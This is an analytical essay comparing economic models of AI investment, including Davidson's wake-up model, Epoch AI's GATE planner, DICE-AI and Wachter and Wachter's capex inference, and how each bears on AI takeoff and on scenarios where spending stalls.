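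Gradual recognition is not in itself a serious problem for the model. Suppose growth in the largest run's share climbs steadily from zero to 75% over four years, instead of all at once. If the wake-up date falls in the middle of those four years, the share ends up the same as after a sudden switch, as long as it stays below the maximum. If the climb only begins on that date, the share ends up about four and a half times smaller than after a sudden switch. A single threshold is therefore a fair simplification if about half of the response has happened when the 6% threshold is reached. Davidson's estimates of the rates are a much larger source of uncertainty than this simplification.

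The order in which people recognise AI's potential matters more, because they control different inputs. A developer can enlarge its training runs by buying chips that would have gone to someone else, but only chipmakers and their suppliers can expand chip production, and they have to commit money to factories years before the chips exist.

If developers move first, they raise the largest run's share of chips to its limit before chip production accelerates, so spending on the run never grows at the full 97%. AI reaches 20% of tasks sooner, but the remaining four orders of magnitude take ten years in the simple calculation instead of eight. If chipmakers move first while developers hold back, the stock of chips grows faster than the runs do. This leaves more room to raise the largest run's share, so developers who recognise AI's potential late can make a much bigger jump.

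The record so far looks more like developers moving first. Davidson expects spending on the largest run to rise 400-fold between 2022 and 2030, a continuous rate of about 75% a year, even without a wake-up. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 88%. Davidson's rate after the wake-up, 97%, is only nine percentage points above Epoch AI's. The wake-up looks like a sharp break in the simulation partly because Davidson stops the largest run from gaining share from 2030 until AI can do 6% of tasks.

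The reviewer also criticised the model's lack of validation, and suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. That would be a useful test of the equations for chips and algorithms, but not of the growth rates after a wake-up, because on Davidson's account the wake-up had not happened by 2022.

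## Third view: investors foresee the returns and spend accordingly

Investors in Davidson's model react to what AI can already do. Economists more often assume that investors look ahead and weigh what they expect to earn against what they give up now. Epoch AI's *GATE* builds that assumption into a compute-based model. It calculates the spending that would be best for the world's consumers, given how AI improves with compute and how the economy responds to AI, so the modeller does not pick a date or threshold at which spending speeds up.

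### The planner's problem

A "social planner" makes all the decisions in GATE. This imaginary authority runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides output between consumption and four kinds of investment: ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, research on chips, and research on algorithms. The planner also divides the year's compute between training new AI and running existing AI, and assigns people to tasks.

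The planner's aim is to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

from the present into the indefinite future. Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The rate β, 5% a year by default, measures impatience. The number η, 1.45 by default, sets how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. At 1.45, an extra dollar is worth only about 37% as much to a household that already consumes twice as much.

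The main constraints are

L × c + I_K + I_Q + I_H + I_A ≤ Y

D + R ≤ F

dE/dt = D

- In the first line, output Y has to cover the consumption of L people and the investment in ordinary capital (I_K), chips (I_Q), chip research (I_H) and algorithm research (I_A). None of these investments can be negative, so the planner cannot turn chips back into consumption.
- In the second, training (D) and running AI (R) share the effective compute F available that year.
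- In the third, all training adds to E, the effective compute in the largest training run.

The share of tasks that AI can perform stays at its starting level until E reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of E until AI can perform every task. The distance between the threshold and the level of E at which AI can perform every task is the effective compute gap, which GATE takes from Davidson. The planner can assign as many "digital workers" to each automated task as the available compute can run.

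A computer solves the problem by guessing every year's decisions, then repeatedly adjusting them to raise lifetime welfare. There are five free choices a year over 160 years, so it adjusts 800 numbers together. Foresight in GATE means only that the calculation that sets spending in 2025 also includes output in 2050.

### Why spending comes before the returns

A planner with foresight counts the returns from tasks that AI will be able to do after more training, as well as from those it can already do. The future tasks yield nothing until E is large enough, so the training has to come first. A planner who looked only at this year's returns would ignore them and buy chips until the last one barely paid for itself on current tasks. GATE also makes it disproportionately expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly, which is a second reason to start early.

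Other considerations favour waiting. Chips will be better next year, and improvements in hardware do nothing for the chips already installed. The household will also be richer later, so extra income then is worth less to it. In growth models of this type, a standard rule gives the return that an investment must earn to justify the sacrifice:

required return = β + η × growth of consumption per person

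With the default settings, the planner requires a return of 7.9% a year if consumption grows at 2%, and 34% if it foresees a boom in which consumption grows at 20%. At 34%, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth about 18 cents today. Chips also lose 30% of their capacity each year, so only about a fifth is left after five years. Heavy spending now therefore makes sense to this planner only if AI will bring large returns soon.

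The 5% for β is, if anything, too high. GATE takes it from official guidance on discounting future consumption, and such rates normally already account for people getting richer. The model then treats the 5% as pure impatience and accounts for rising wealth again through η. An unusually patient planner therefore does not explain the results that follow.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with GATE's default settings, the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP. Both worked on GATE, Andrei Potlogea as an economist at the University of Edinburgh and Anson Ho as a researcher at Epoch AI.

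GATE's planner immediately raises AI spending to about eighty times the model's inputs for the start of 2025, which are $200 billion a year for compute, $100 billion for chip research and $5 billion for algorithm research. The share of gross world product that the planner spends on AI is more than twice Davidson's ceiling on compute spending, and about forty times the share that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026.

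The planner's economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI to automate 50–70% of them. Potlogea and Ho expected the model to produce very fast growth, but were surprised by how soon it came and how little automation it required.

In GATE, automating only some tasks can still raise output greatly. Tasks complement each other, so the ones that AI cannot do hold back the rest, which economists call a Baumol effect. But by default, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and everybody moved to the other 70%, the economy's effective supply of labour would rise about 2.5-fold. If it did so for 60% of tasks, the supply would rise about tenfold. These are limits on the level of output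 rather than on its growth, but a 2.5-fold rise spread over five years is growth of 20% a year, provided that ordinary capital grows as fast.

Potlogea and Ho explain the size of the investment by the world's wage bill, which is around $50 trillion a year. AI that could do all work would capture much of that. Suppose full automation would be worth $50 trillion a year. Without discounting, a single outlay of $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months. If full automation were five years away and investors required the 34% return of a boom, the same outlay would have to bring it forward by nearly two years.

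Almost all of the $25 trillion appears to be spent in anticipation of future AI. GATE sets the starting share of automated tasks so that the model's spending on compute matches the actual share of output that goes to computing. Actual spending is therefore roughly what today's AI would justify in the model, and the rest of the $25 trillion presumably reflects what the planner knows about AI that nobody has trained yet.

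### Making the planner less well informed

GATE has optional settings that bring the planner closer to real investors. Two change what the planner believes about the returns, and a third changes what happens to workers.

The research wedge, ξ, accounts for benefits that firms cannot capture. When one laboratory finds a better algorithm, competitors soon copy it, so private firms have less reason to pay for research than society does. The wedge makes the planner underestimate what research will achieve. The planner makes one plan based on this underestimate and follows it for the whole simulation, even as research turns out better than expected.

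Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. This sounds like evidence that the capture of benefits hardly matters, but the test is probably a weak one. The wedge applies only to research, and most AI spending at the start of the simulation goes on compute. It may also be milder than it sounds. In one description in GATE, the planner sees only a tenth of the money spent on research. The growth of chip and algorithm efficiency depends on that money raised to the power of 0.14, so dividing the money by ten lowers the expected growth by only 28%. An appendix describes the wedge differently, as cutting the perceived returns themselves by the factor ξ, which would be a reduction of 90%. (The printed formula for the marginal return matches neither description. It leaves out a factor of 1/ξ, and taken literally it would make research look more attractive.)

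The uncertainty setting has a larger effect. The planner doesn't know how automation will respond to compute, so it assigns probabilities to several possible paths. The paths coincide at first, but some level off before AI can do everything. The planner maximises expected welfare across the paths and rules one out once a larger training run shows it to be false, leaving the relative odds of the others unchanged.

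For example, suppose the planner thinks automation is equally likely to stop at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of tasks. The planner's estimate of the chance of full automation starts at 20%. It rises to 25% when AI passes the first level, then to 33%, 50% and finally 100% as it passes the others. The planner learns nothing between levels, however well AI is doing.

Potlogea and Ho used a simpler version, with a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it reaches all of them. Together with the research wedge, this lowers AI investment in the first year from 24% of GWP to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. The odds stay at 50% until AI passes the 30% mark, when investors become certain that full automation will follow. Investment should then jump, much as it does after Davidson's wake-up, but here the jump results from investors' own reasoning.

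This treatment of uncertainty still favours heavy spending. The planner can learn about the true path only through larger training runs, so it learns nothing by waiting. And in every simulation the true path leads to full automation, because Epoch AI was mainly interested in the transition to AI that can do all work. The planner may allow for a world in which AI stalls at 30% and most of the money is wasted, but GATE never simulates one, so the planner's doubts can only turn out to be excessive.

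The last setting assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over never work again, instead of moving freely to other tasks. Unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks then raises the effective supply of labour about 1.7-fold instead of 2.5-fold, because the displaced workers don't join those doing the other 70%. When this setting, the wedge and the uncertainty are all switched on, the economy still grows at 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew in their best years of the twentieth century. Growth still passes 30% a year around full automation.

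Potlogea and Ho could have added more obstacles until the results looked reasonable. They were reluctant to, because at some point the modeller is just forcing the model to give the desired answer. That worry is fair, but without those obstacles the default results are a poor forecast. They show what follows from a few assumptions about AI when there are hardly any obstacles.

### Is the world underinvesting, or is the model wrong?

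Actual spending may fall so far short of the planner's because the world is investing too little in AI. Potlogea and Ho think the simulations should move people at least somewhat towards this view. They suggest several reasons why investors might hold back. Firms may be unable to capture the benefits, or may fear that governments will restrict AI or tax away unusually high profits. Investors may also dislike bets with unknown odds, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy other investors.

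The other possibility is that GATE is wrong about the returns and investors can see this. Potlogea and Ho accept that this may be so and say they can't identify the main cause of the gap.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub admires the model and recommends publication, but he notes that a planner's solution matches a market's only if markets are sufficiently complete and somebody pays researchers for the benefits they create for others. He would like to see how taxes, subsidies and other distortions change the path of investment. He thinks they could have large effects on timelines and would be easy to add.

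Golub also doubts the usual assumption that firms do too little AI research. AI brings risks that firms don't bear, such as losing control of weapons, so slowing down may be good for society. Where the winner takes most of the market, firms may overinvest to gain the monopoly. Potlogea and Ho also say that anyone arguing for more investment must weigh the harms of AI development against the gains. The planner's objective includes only consumption, so $25 trillion is the best investment only for a society that ignores those harms.

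Neither of these points explains why actual spending is so low. Private investors mostly ignore the risks to society, so those risks don't reduce their spending. If races push firms to spend more than a planner would, then whatever limits their spending must also be strong enough to outweigh that pressure.

The growth forecast can't settle the question either. The forecast of 23% growth in 2027 assumes that the planner invests a quarter of world output, and nobody has invested anything close to that. The economy's slower growth will therefore be little evidence of what would have happened with that much investment.

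Interest rates are more informative. GATE doesn't calculate them, but the rule above implies that people who expected consumption to grow at 20% a year would want a return of about 34% a year to postpone any of it. Governments of rich countries borrow at single-digit rates. Firms' failure to capture the benefits of AI would not explain this gap, because consumers would then get the benefits and still expect to be much richer. The low rates suggest that most people do not expect the boom. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what AI will do, which either investors underestimate or GATE overestimates.

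There are good reasons to think GATE overrates it, at least over a few years. The $50 trillion wage bill includes the wages of manual workers, and the model assumes that more training will enable AI to do manual work just as it does other tasks, although robots have progressed more slowly than software. The model also leaves out the data that AI needs for training. Golub adds that it keeps constant how much people and AI complement each other. An AI system that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace that person, and he suspects that many of the model's predictions would change if this relationship could evolve.

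Other omissions make GATE more conservative. It holds general productivity constant, so AI never speeds up science outside chips and algorithms. Potlogea and Ho point out that critics attack the model from both sides, and that some AI researchers consider it far too conservative because AI in the model cannot rapidly improve its own software unless the whole economy grows too.

The dollar figure also exaggerates the gap in chips, because of the model's adjustment costs (the part of an investment lost through expanding quickly). If the world's AI chips were worth $500 billion at the start of 2025 and the planner spent $20 trillion on new ones, only about $0.8 trillion of that would end up as chips under GATE's formula, and the stock would grow about 2.3-fold in the year. Europe 2031 puts the actual growth of global AI compute at about 2.2-fold a year, which firms have achieved for a small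 fraction of the money. The formula seems to greatly overstate these losses at this scale, so $25 trillion is a bad guide to how much the world should spend. The weaker claim, that somewhat more investment would pay, could still be right.

### A planner who expects less of AI

Foresight doesn't always produce a path like GATE's. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. DICE-AI also has a planner who maximises lifetime welfare. Each period, the planner divides the output left after climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions among consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment.

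AI raises output by helping people to innovate, which speeds up productivity growth, and by automating work, which the model represents as a rising share of income going to capital. Ye and colleagues consider two futures. In one, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows at about 2.1% a year. In the other, it resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% by 2100.

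In Ye and colleagues' model, AI both helps innovation and automates work, and the best share of output to invest in it first falls and later rises. They separate the causes by running the model with one effect at a time. When AI only helps innovation, the share declines because early research is very rewarding but new ideas become harder to find. The share generally rises when AI only automates work, because the benefits of automation arrive slowly, mostly from mid-century on.

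In the modest future with weak climate policy, the share is 1.96% in 2050 and 3.25% in 2100. In the industrial-revolution future it is 5.1% in 2100, and a policy that keeps warming below 2°C raises it to 12.7%. Climate policy makes AI a better investment, even though AI causes a net increase in emissions, because unchecked warming would destroy much of the output that AI makes possible.

The shape differs from what one would expect in GATE because automation means different things in the two models. In DICE-AI, it can raise capital's share of income from 30% to at most 34% in the modest future and 40% in the other, so workers always earn most of the income. In GATE, it ends with AI able to do all work, and a few years of heavy training make that happen much sooner. GATE also has no innovation effect outside AI, so it has no equivalent of the early decline in DICE-AI.

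The planner in DICE-AI discounts future welfare at only 1.1% a year, against 5% in GATE, and should therefore be more willing to invest, so patience does not explain the difference. How much AI is expected to deliver matters far more, as the figures for 2025 show. With the best carbon price, Ye and colleagues have the planner spend about $0.04 trillion on cutting emissions that year. This is about 1% of AI investment in the modest future and 0.2% in the industrial-revolution future, which implies AI investment of roughly $4 trillion and $20 trillion. The published figures are heavily rounded, so the $20 trillion figure could be anything from $14 trillion to $30 trillion, in 2019 dollars at purchasing power parity.

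A planner who expects an industrial revolution thus starts with an outlay about as large as GATE's, even though growth in DICE-AI never comes near 20%. This is probably partly because DICE-AI has no penalty for expanding quickly. A planner with perfect foresight and a very valuable technology will want to build a great deal of it immediately. Even in the modest future, the planner's $4 trillion is nearly ten times the $0.42 trillion that Ye and colleagues estimate the world invested in AI in 2020.

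## Fourth view: firms are betting on an uncertain boom

The planners in GATE and DICE-AI start with beliefs about AI and work out how much to spend on it. Wachter and Wachter instead use what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are spending to work out how productive AI would have to become for that spending to pay off. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference.

Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72. The National Bureau of Economic Research released their working paper in June 2026, without peer review.

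### Why a jump in productivity causes a burst of spending

The model divides the economy into an AI sector, which stands for the five companies, and everything else. Each sector produces

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where Y is yearly output, K is capital and z is productivity. The number α, set at 1/3, measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. In any year there is a probability p that a boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by e^ξ. The rest of the economy has no booms.

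Wachter and Wachter adapted this from models of rare disasters, in which a shock destroys productivity and capital in the same proportion. Firms in those models still have the right amount of capital afterwards, so they don't change their investment. An AI boom, however, raises productivity without creating any data centres, so firms suddenly own far less capital than they could profitably use and spend heavily to catch up.

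The amount of capital they want follows in four steps.

1. One more dollar of capital adds α × (z/K)^(1−α) to yearly output. This amount shrinks as K grows relative to z.
2. Firms have to order equipment before they know whether a boom is coming. A boom would make the extra output e^((1−α)ξ) times larger, so on average it is larger by a factor of Ω = (1 − p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ).
3. Holding a dollar of capital for a year costs r + δ, where r is the return that investors require and δ is the share of its value that the equipment loses. Wachter and Wachter set r at 15% and δ at 25% for AI, so each dollar has to earn 40 cents a year.
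4. Firms keep buying until the expected extra output has fallen to that cost. Solving for K gives K* = z × (αΩ / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α)).

Desired capital, K*, is proportional to z, so a firm whose productivity doubles wants twice as much capital. It also rises with Ω, which captures the value of a possible further boom. A 50% chance that productivity will rise 2.7-fold next year gives an Ω of about 1.47, which raises desired capital by 78% before any boom happens.

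### The jump that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI productivity jumped once, before 2024, and that the five companies have been catching up since. The companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that just replaced worn-out equipment, and equipment loses 25% of its value a year, they started with $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.

Their capex for 2024 to 2027, with forecasts for the last two years, adds up to

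226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion.

In the simplest version of the model, firms close the whole gap in the first year. They replace $155 billion of old equipment and expand the stock from $620 billion to 620x, where x is the jump in productivity. For the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. So

2,452 = 155 + 620 × (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620x,

which gives x ≈ 2.69. Yearly investment rises sevenfold between 2022 and 2027, but the implied jump is much smaller because part of the spending is a one-off expansion and much of the rest replaces old chips.

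The figure for 2027 is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since none of the companies has issued guidance for that year. But even if spending in 2027 only equalled the forecast for 2026, the jump would still be about 2.4.

A bigger problem is the timing, because the simple version puts nearly half of the spending in the first year and then has it drop to about $420 billion a year, while actual spending has accelerated every year since 2023. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the standard way of adding adjustment costs doesn't help, because it also makes spending slow over time. Applying their depreciation rate to each year's capex gives a capital stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the starting stock. If the companies want that much capital because of a past jump alone, the jump was 3.5-fold.

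But the companies may also be building for a boom that has not happened yet. Suppose that in 2027 they see a 50% chance of a jump the following year. The same $2.2 trillion would then make sense if there had already been a 2.2-fold jump and the next would be the same size, or if there had been no jump yet and the next would be 6.8-fold. Wachter and Wachter exclude these readings by assuming that firms give no weight to further booms until 2028, which they admit is unrealistic. The spending is therefore good evidence that the companies expect a lot from AI, but we can infer little from it about how much has already arrived.

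The result also depends on how long AI capital lasts. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, attributes about a third of the cost of an AI campus to buildings and power infrastructure, which outlast chips. Using a similar split, Wachter and Wachter calculate an average depreciation rate of 15%. The starting stock is then larger, and the same spending implies a jump of only 2.2. They still use 2.7 in their alternative scenarios, arguing that a real change in productivity should not depend on accounting conventions. This defence is weak because the 2.7 itself came from an assumption about depreciation.

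### Two coin flips

For the rest of the decade, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same chance again in 2030. This gives three scenarios, with the names that they use:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra cumulative GDP growth | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5 points | 8% | $441 billion |
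| Transformative | One | 50% | 20 points | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The growth figures come from multiplying the AI sector's output. In the model, the sector produced about 3% of total output before the boom, so producing about 2.7 times as much adds roughly 5% to GDP. Each further jump adds more because the sector is already larger. Wachter and Wachter date these gains to 2030, but the figures assume that capital has fully adjusted, which would take several more years if a jump came in 2030 itself.

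The moderate estimate is less sensitive to the assumptions than the others. If only half of the $155 billion in 2022 was for AI, and the other half has continued unchanged, the implied jump is 4.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. The moderate gain stays at about 5 points, because the AI sector starts smaller but grows by a larger multiple. But each further jump is also 4.4-fold, so the singularity gain more than doubles, to roughly 130 points. Readers can try other inputs in Jessica Wachter's spreadsheet, the *AI transition calculator*.

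In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains the 50% chance, which is not drawn from investment data, by saying that "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip". The 50% chance lasts only two years because, if it were permanent, expected earnings would grow faster than investors discount them, and AI firms would be worth an infinite amount. After two years, the chance falls to 4% a year.

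Even 50% odds imply about 26 points of extra growth, averaged over the three scenarios. Teddy Downey, who interviewed Wachter for The Capitol Forum, suggested that 30% might be more realistic, which would lower the average to 16 points.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the moderate scenario the most relevant for decisions and the other two "tail scenarios". That label doesn't fit Wachter and Wachter's own probabilities, which give those two a combined 75%. But Windfall Trust is right that they rest on speculation about further booms, which the spending data cannot confirm.

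Other economists would object mainly to the singularity scenario, in which the economy grows by nearly 11% a year between 2024 and 2030 once normal growth of 2.5% is included. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, while Wachter and Wachter give it a one in four chance by 2030. The transformative scenario implies growth of about 5% a year, close to the 4–5% that Moll and Imas call a more reasonable baseline.

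The last column of the table matters most for a takeoff model. If no further boom comes, the companies eventually need only $441 billion a year to replace old equipment, 60% less than the estimate for 2027. With one further boom, they settle at $1,186 billion a year, just 9% above that estimate. AI productivity would therefore have to nearly triple again for yearly spending to stay at about its 2027 level. A modeller who extends the recent trend in capex into the 2030s in effect assumes that booms will keep arriving every few years.

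Even two further booms would fall short of a complete takeoff. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described AI systems that would do the work of millions of exceptional scientists. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year. That would take about one more boom than their singularity scenario.

### Testing the inference

The calculation assumes that the companies maximise their value. Jessica Wachter acknowledged in The Capitol Forum interview that this was assumed in advance, and defended it by saying that the largest companies had allocated capital well over the past 20 years. Downey objected that they had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta's big spending on new ventures such as the metaverse had mostly failed.

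Careful managers can all be wrong at the same time, as telecommunications companies were about demand for fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter therefore claim to estimate the jump that managers believe in, which may be larger than the real one. For a while the difference hardly affects takeoff, because firms buy just as many chips when their belief is mistaken.

They also assume that the last dollar of investment just breaks even. If companies hold back to protect high profits, or can't get enough chips, the last dollar earns more than it costs and the true jump is larger than 2.7. If companies count on a government rescue, they will accept worse odds and the true jump is smaller. The model includes neither monopoly profits nor bailouts.

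Another assumption is that investors supply as much capital as the companies want at an unchanged required return, so the required return cancels out when capital before the boom is compared with capital after it. Cheaper capital would make firms invest more without any gain in productivity, but it cannot explain much of this surge. Lowering the required return from 15% to 10% would raise desired capital by only 22%. For desired capital to rise 2.7-fold, the required return would have to fall to about minus 4%.

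The 15% required return is more likely to be too low than too high. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capex to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they will depend more on outside investors. If those investors require 20%, the same spending implies a jump of 3.2.

The step from company earnings to GDP is less secure. Kshirsagar (2026), in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*, distinguishes between AI companies recovering their costs from a share of new growth and recovering them from money that employers now pay to workers. Wachter and Wachter leave the output of other sectors unchanged, so in their model all of the AI sector's gains add to GDP. Their growth figures are too high to the extent that AI companies displace other businesses and workers who then produce less. But the model also ignores any benefit that other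 industries get from cheap AI, and Jessica Wachter agrees that this omission makes the figures too low.

Separate estimates suggest that the companies need more than modest success. Kshirsagar reports scenarios from the Anthropic Institute in which AI adds 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% to US GDP in 2030. The lowest is worth $540 billion a year, less than the five companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. According to The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US AI sector would need $3.55 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return. That figure falls between the AI sector's annual output in two of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, about $2 trillion in the moderate one and $5.5 trillion in the transformative one, though revenue and output are different measures.

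### Spending to stay in the race

A company might also invest heavily because it fears losing to its competitors. Suppose that five firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each firm's best choice is to spend $16 billion, which brings the total to $80 billion, even if $20 billion of equipment would have been enough to serve the market. Each firm's last dollar breaks even, as the inference requires, but it does so by reducing the other firms' chances of winning.

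Wachter and Wachter test this possibility by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jumps range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the jump is large even for individual firms.

This test doesn't remove the problem. A company that expects to take its rivals' customers will want more capital even if its productivity stays the same, and the formula counts that extra capital as productivity. Oracle's 6.1 is probably due in part to its expansion from a small base, since its capex in 2022 was only $5 billion.

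Racing can also make firms invest before they are convinced. A company that is unsure about demand would normally gain by waiting, because it can't easily recover the cost of a data centre that nobody needs. But *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that AI firms could lose users and ground to competitors, including Chinese ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows formally that the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. That argument assumes that the winner takes everything, which is too strong for today's market, where several companies sell similar AI systems.

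It is still unclear how much racing adds to capex. Gan separates the pressure to race into impatience, the neglect of risks that all developers share, and the contest itself. But compute follows a fixed path in that model, so the results don't measure how much more compute racing labs would buy.

Earnings would help distinguish a race from a boom. Jessica Wachter expects that the spending will be justified only if the companies' earnings rise roughly as much as their productivity by 2030. If capacity keeps growing much faster than earnings, racing or misplaced optimism becomes the better explanation.

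The two motives also imply different endings to the investment boom. Firms catching up with a productivity boom slow down as they approach the amount of capital they want, whereas firms in a race may build well past that point because none wants to stop first. When one cuts back, the others have less reason to continue.

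## Fifth view: spending stalls before the returns arrive

In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, yearly AI investment eventually falls by 60% because firms have all the capital they want. Spending could also stop growing or fall before AI has delivered transformative returns, and for worse reasons.

Spending could stall without AI failing. Capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2026. If it now grew by 50% a year, which is slower than in either of the past two years, it would reach $3.8 trillion in 2030, or about 12% of today's US GDP. Housing investment was 6.6% of GDP at the peak of its boom in 2005, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Nobody could keep up such spending for long unless AI was already earning trillions of dollars a year. So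 unless AI becomes transformative more or less on schedule, the growth in spending that has driven much of its progress will end.

### Disappointing returns

Investors may withdraw because each further improvement in AI costs too much. The philosopher Toby Ord expects something similar. In *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", by which he means slower progress in AI, not a crash in spending. His reasoning rests partly on inference scaling, which lets a model compute for longer on each question. He thinks its costs are exploding, and that a benchmark that ignores cost may not show the problem. He also thinks that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, mainly improves skills where a computer can check the answer.

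The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest current training runs costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. If revenue doesn't follow, companies may cut their investment sharply. Training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

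The returns could also arrive, but late. Slok (2026), in *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem*, asks what happens if the payoff takes longer than most analysts assume, and notes that the price of AI output keeps falling while Chinese models gain ground. A delay matters because lenders expect repayment on fixed dates. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back*, reported in October that financiers had begun to openly doubt that the spending could pay off. New AI products can also take revenue from a company's older ones. Alphabet earns less from searches in its AI Mode than from ordinary searches, according to Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026), so part of its AI revenue only replaces revenue lost from ordinary searches.

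The bank UBS has listed what would make it reconsider its spending forecasts, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Most are disappointments, such as slower revenue growth at AI developers, or bigger investments that fail to bring correspondingly better AI. But UBS would also reconsider if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for compute. Spending could then fall while effective compute kept rising, so a drop in capex wouldn't necessarily slow takeoff.

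### A limit on what firms and markets can fund

Spending may also level off while investors still believe in AI, because no one can raise enough money to keep doubling it. Vladimir Nesov makes this kind of argument in *Slowdown After 2028*. He expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. At that rate, repeating the scale-up of the six or so years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

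Goldman Sachs has tried to estimate the limit. In June 2026, its most optimistic case had the largest cloud companies spending $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to 龙's article *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Goldman based that amount on the cash the companies generate and how much the market for highly rated corporate debt could absorb.

By September, Goldman expected the five companies to reach $1.4 trillion a year later, in 2028. *Goldman Sachs*, an article on the Greek business news site newmoney, gives the forecast growth rates as nearly 100% in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. UBS, which counts AI spending more broadly, expects $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, when growth falls to 7%. Slok reports that analysts on average expect capex to stay at roughly 3% of US GDP from 2027 to 2029.

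If the largest run keeps its share of the money, spending that doubles in a year adds 69 percentage points to the continuous growth rate of effective compute in the growth identity, while spending that grows 12% adds 11 points. A slowdown from doubling to 12% growth would therefore remove most of the effect of rising budgets, even if nobody cut a budget.

Forecasts of a plateau have a poor record, though. In June analysts expected spending to grow only 22% in 2027, to about $920 billion, but by September their average forecast was $1.1 trillion. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* reports that analysts have raised their forecasts for the five companies' 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with a usual revision of 33%. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce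 has raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60% for a group of nine companies, four of them Chinese. Whenever they make a forecast, analysts seem to expect growth to slow about two years later, so the forecast of 12% growth for 2028 is weak evidence of a stall.

A better reason to expect slower growth is that the companies' capex now exceeds their operating cash flow. Shortages of power, labour and memory chips could also limit spending even when money is available. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, below the expected $50 billion, and Portfolio attributes the difference to suppliers' delays rather than to restraint by Microsoft.

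### A financial shock

Investors could stop funding AI companies before either of these things happens. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, comes closest to predicting this. He thinks investors have become reluctant to fund AI and that the investment cycle may have peaked, or at least entered a correction, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* and The Tribune's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns*.

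The danger is a loop in which falling share prices make it harder to raise money, so companies postpone data centres. Chipmakers and equipment suppliers then lose orders, so they invest less and share prices fall further. Fakti.bg's Bulgarian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis describes this risk and quotes the columnist James Mackintosh as saying that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has already burst. He thinks it is too early to say whether a larger AI bubble is also deflating.

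Part of the loop was visible in late 2026. On 20 November the S&P 500, the main American share index, closed more than 10% below the record it had set six weeks earlier, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*. PYMNTS reported in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* that 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey that month expected at least one large cloud company to announce a capex cut within six months.

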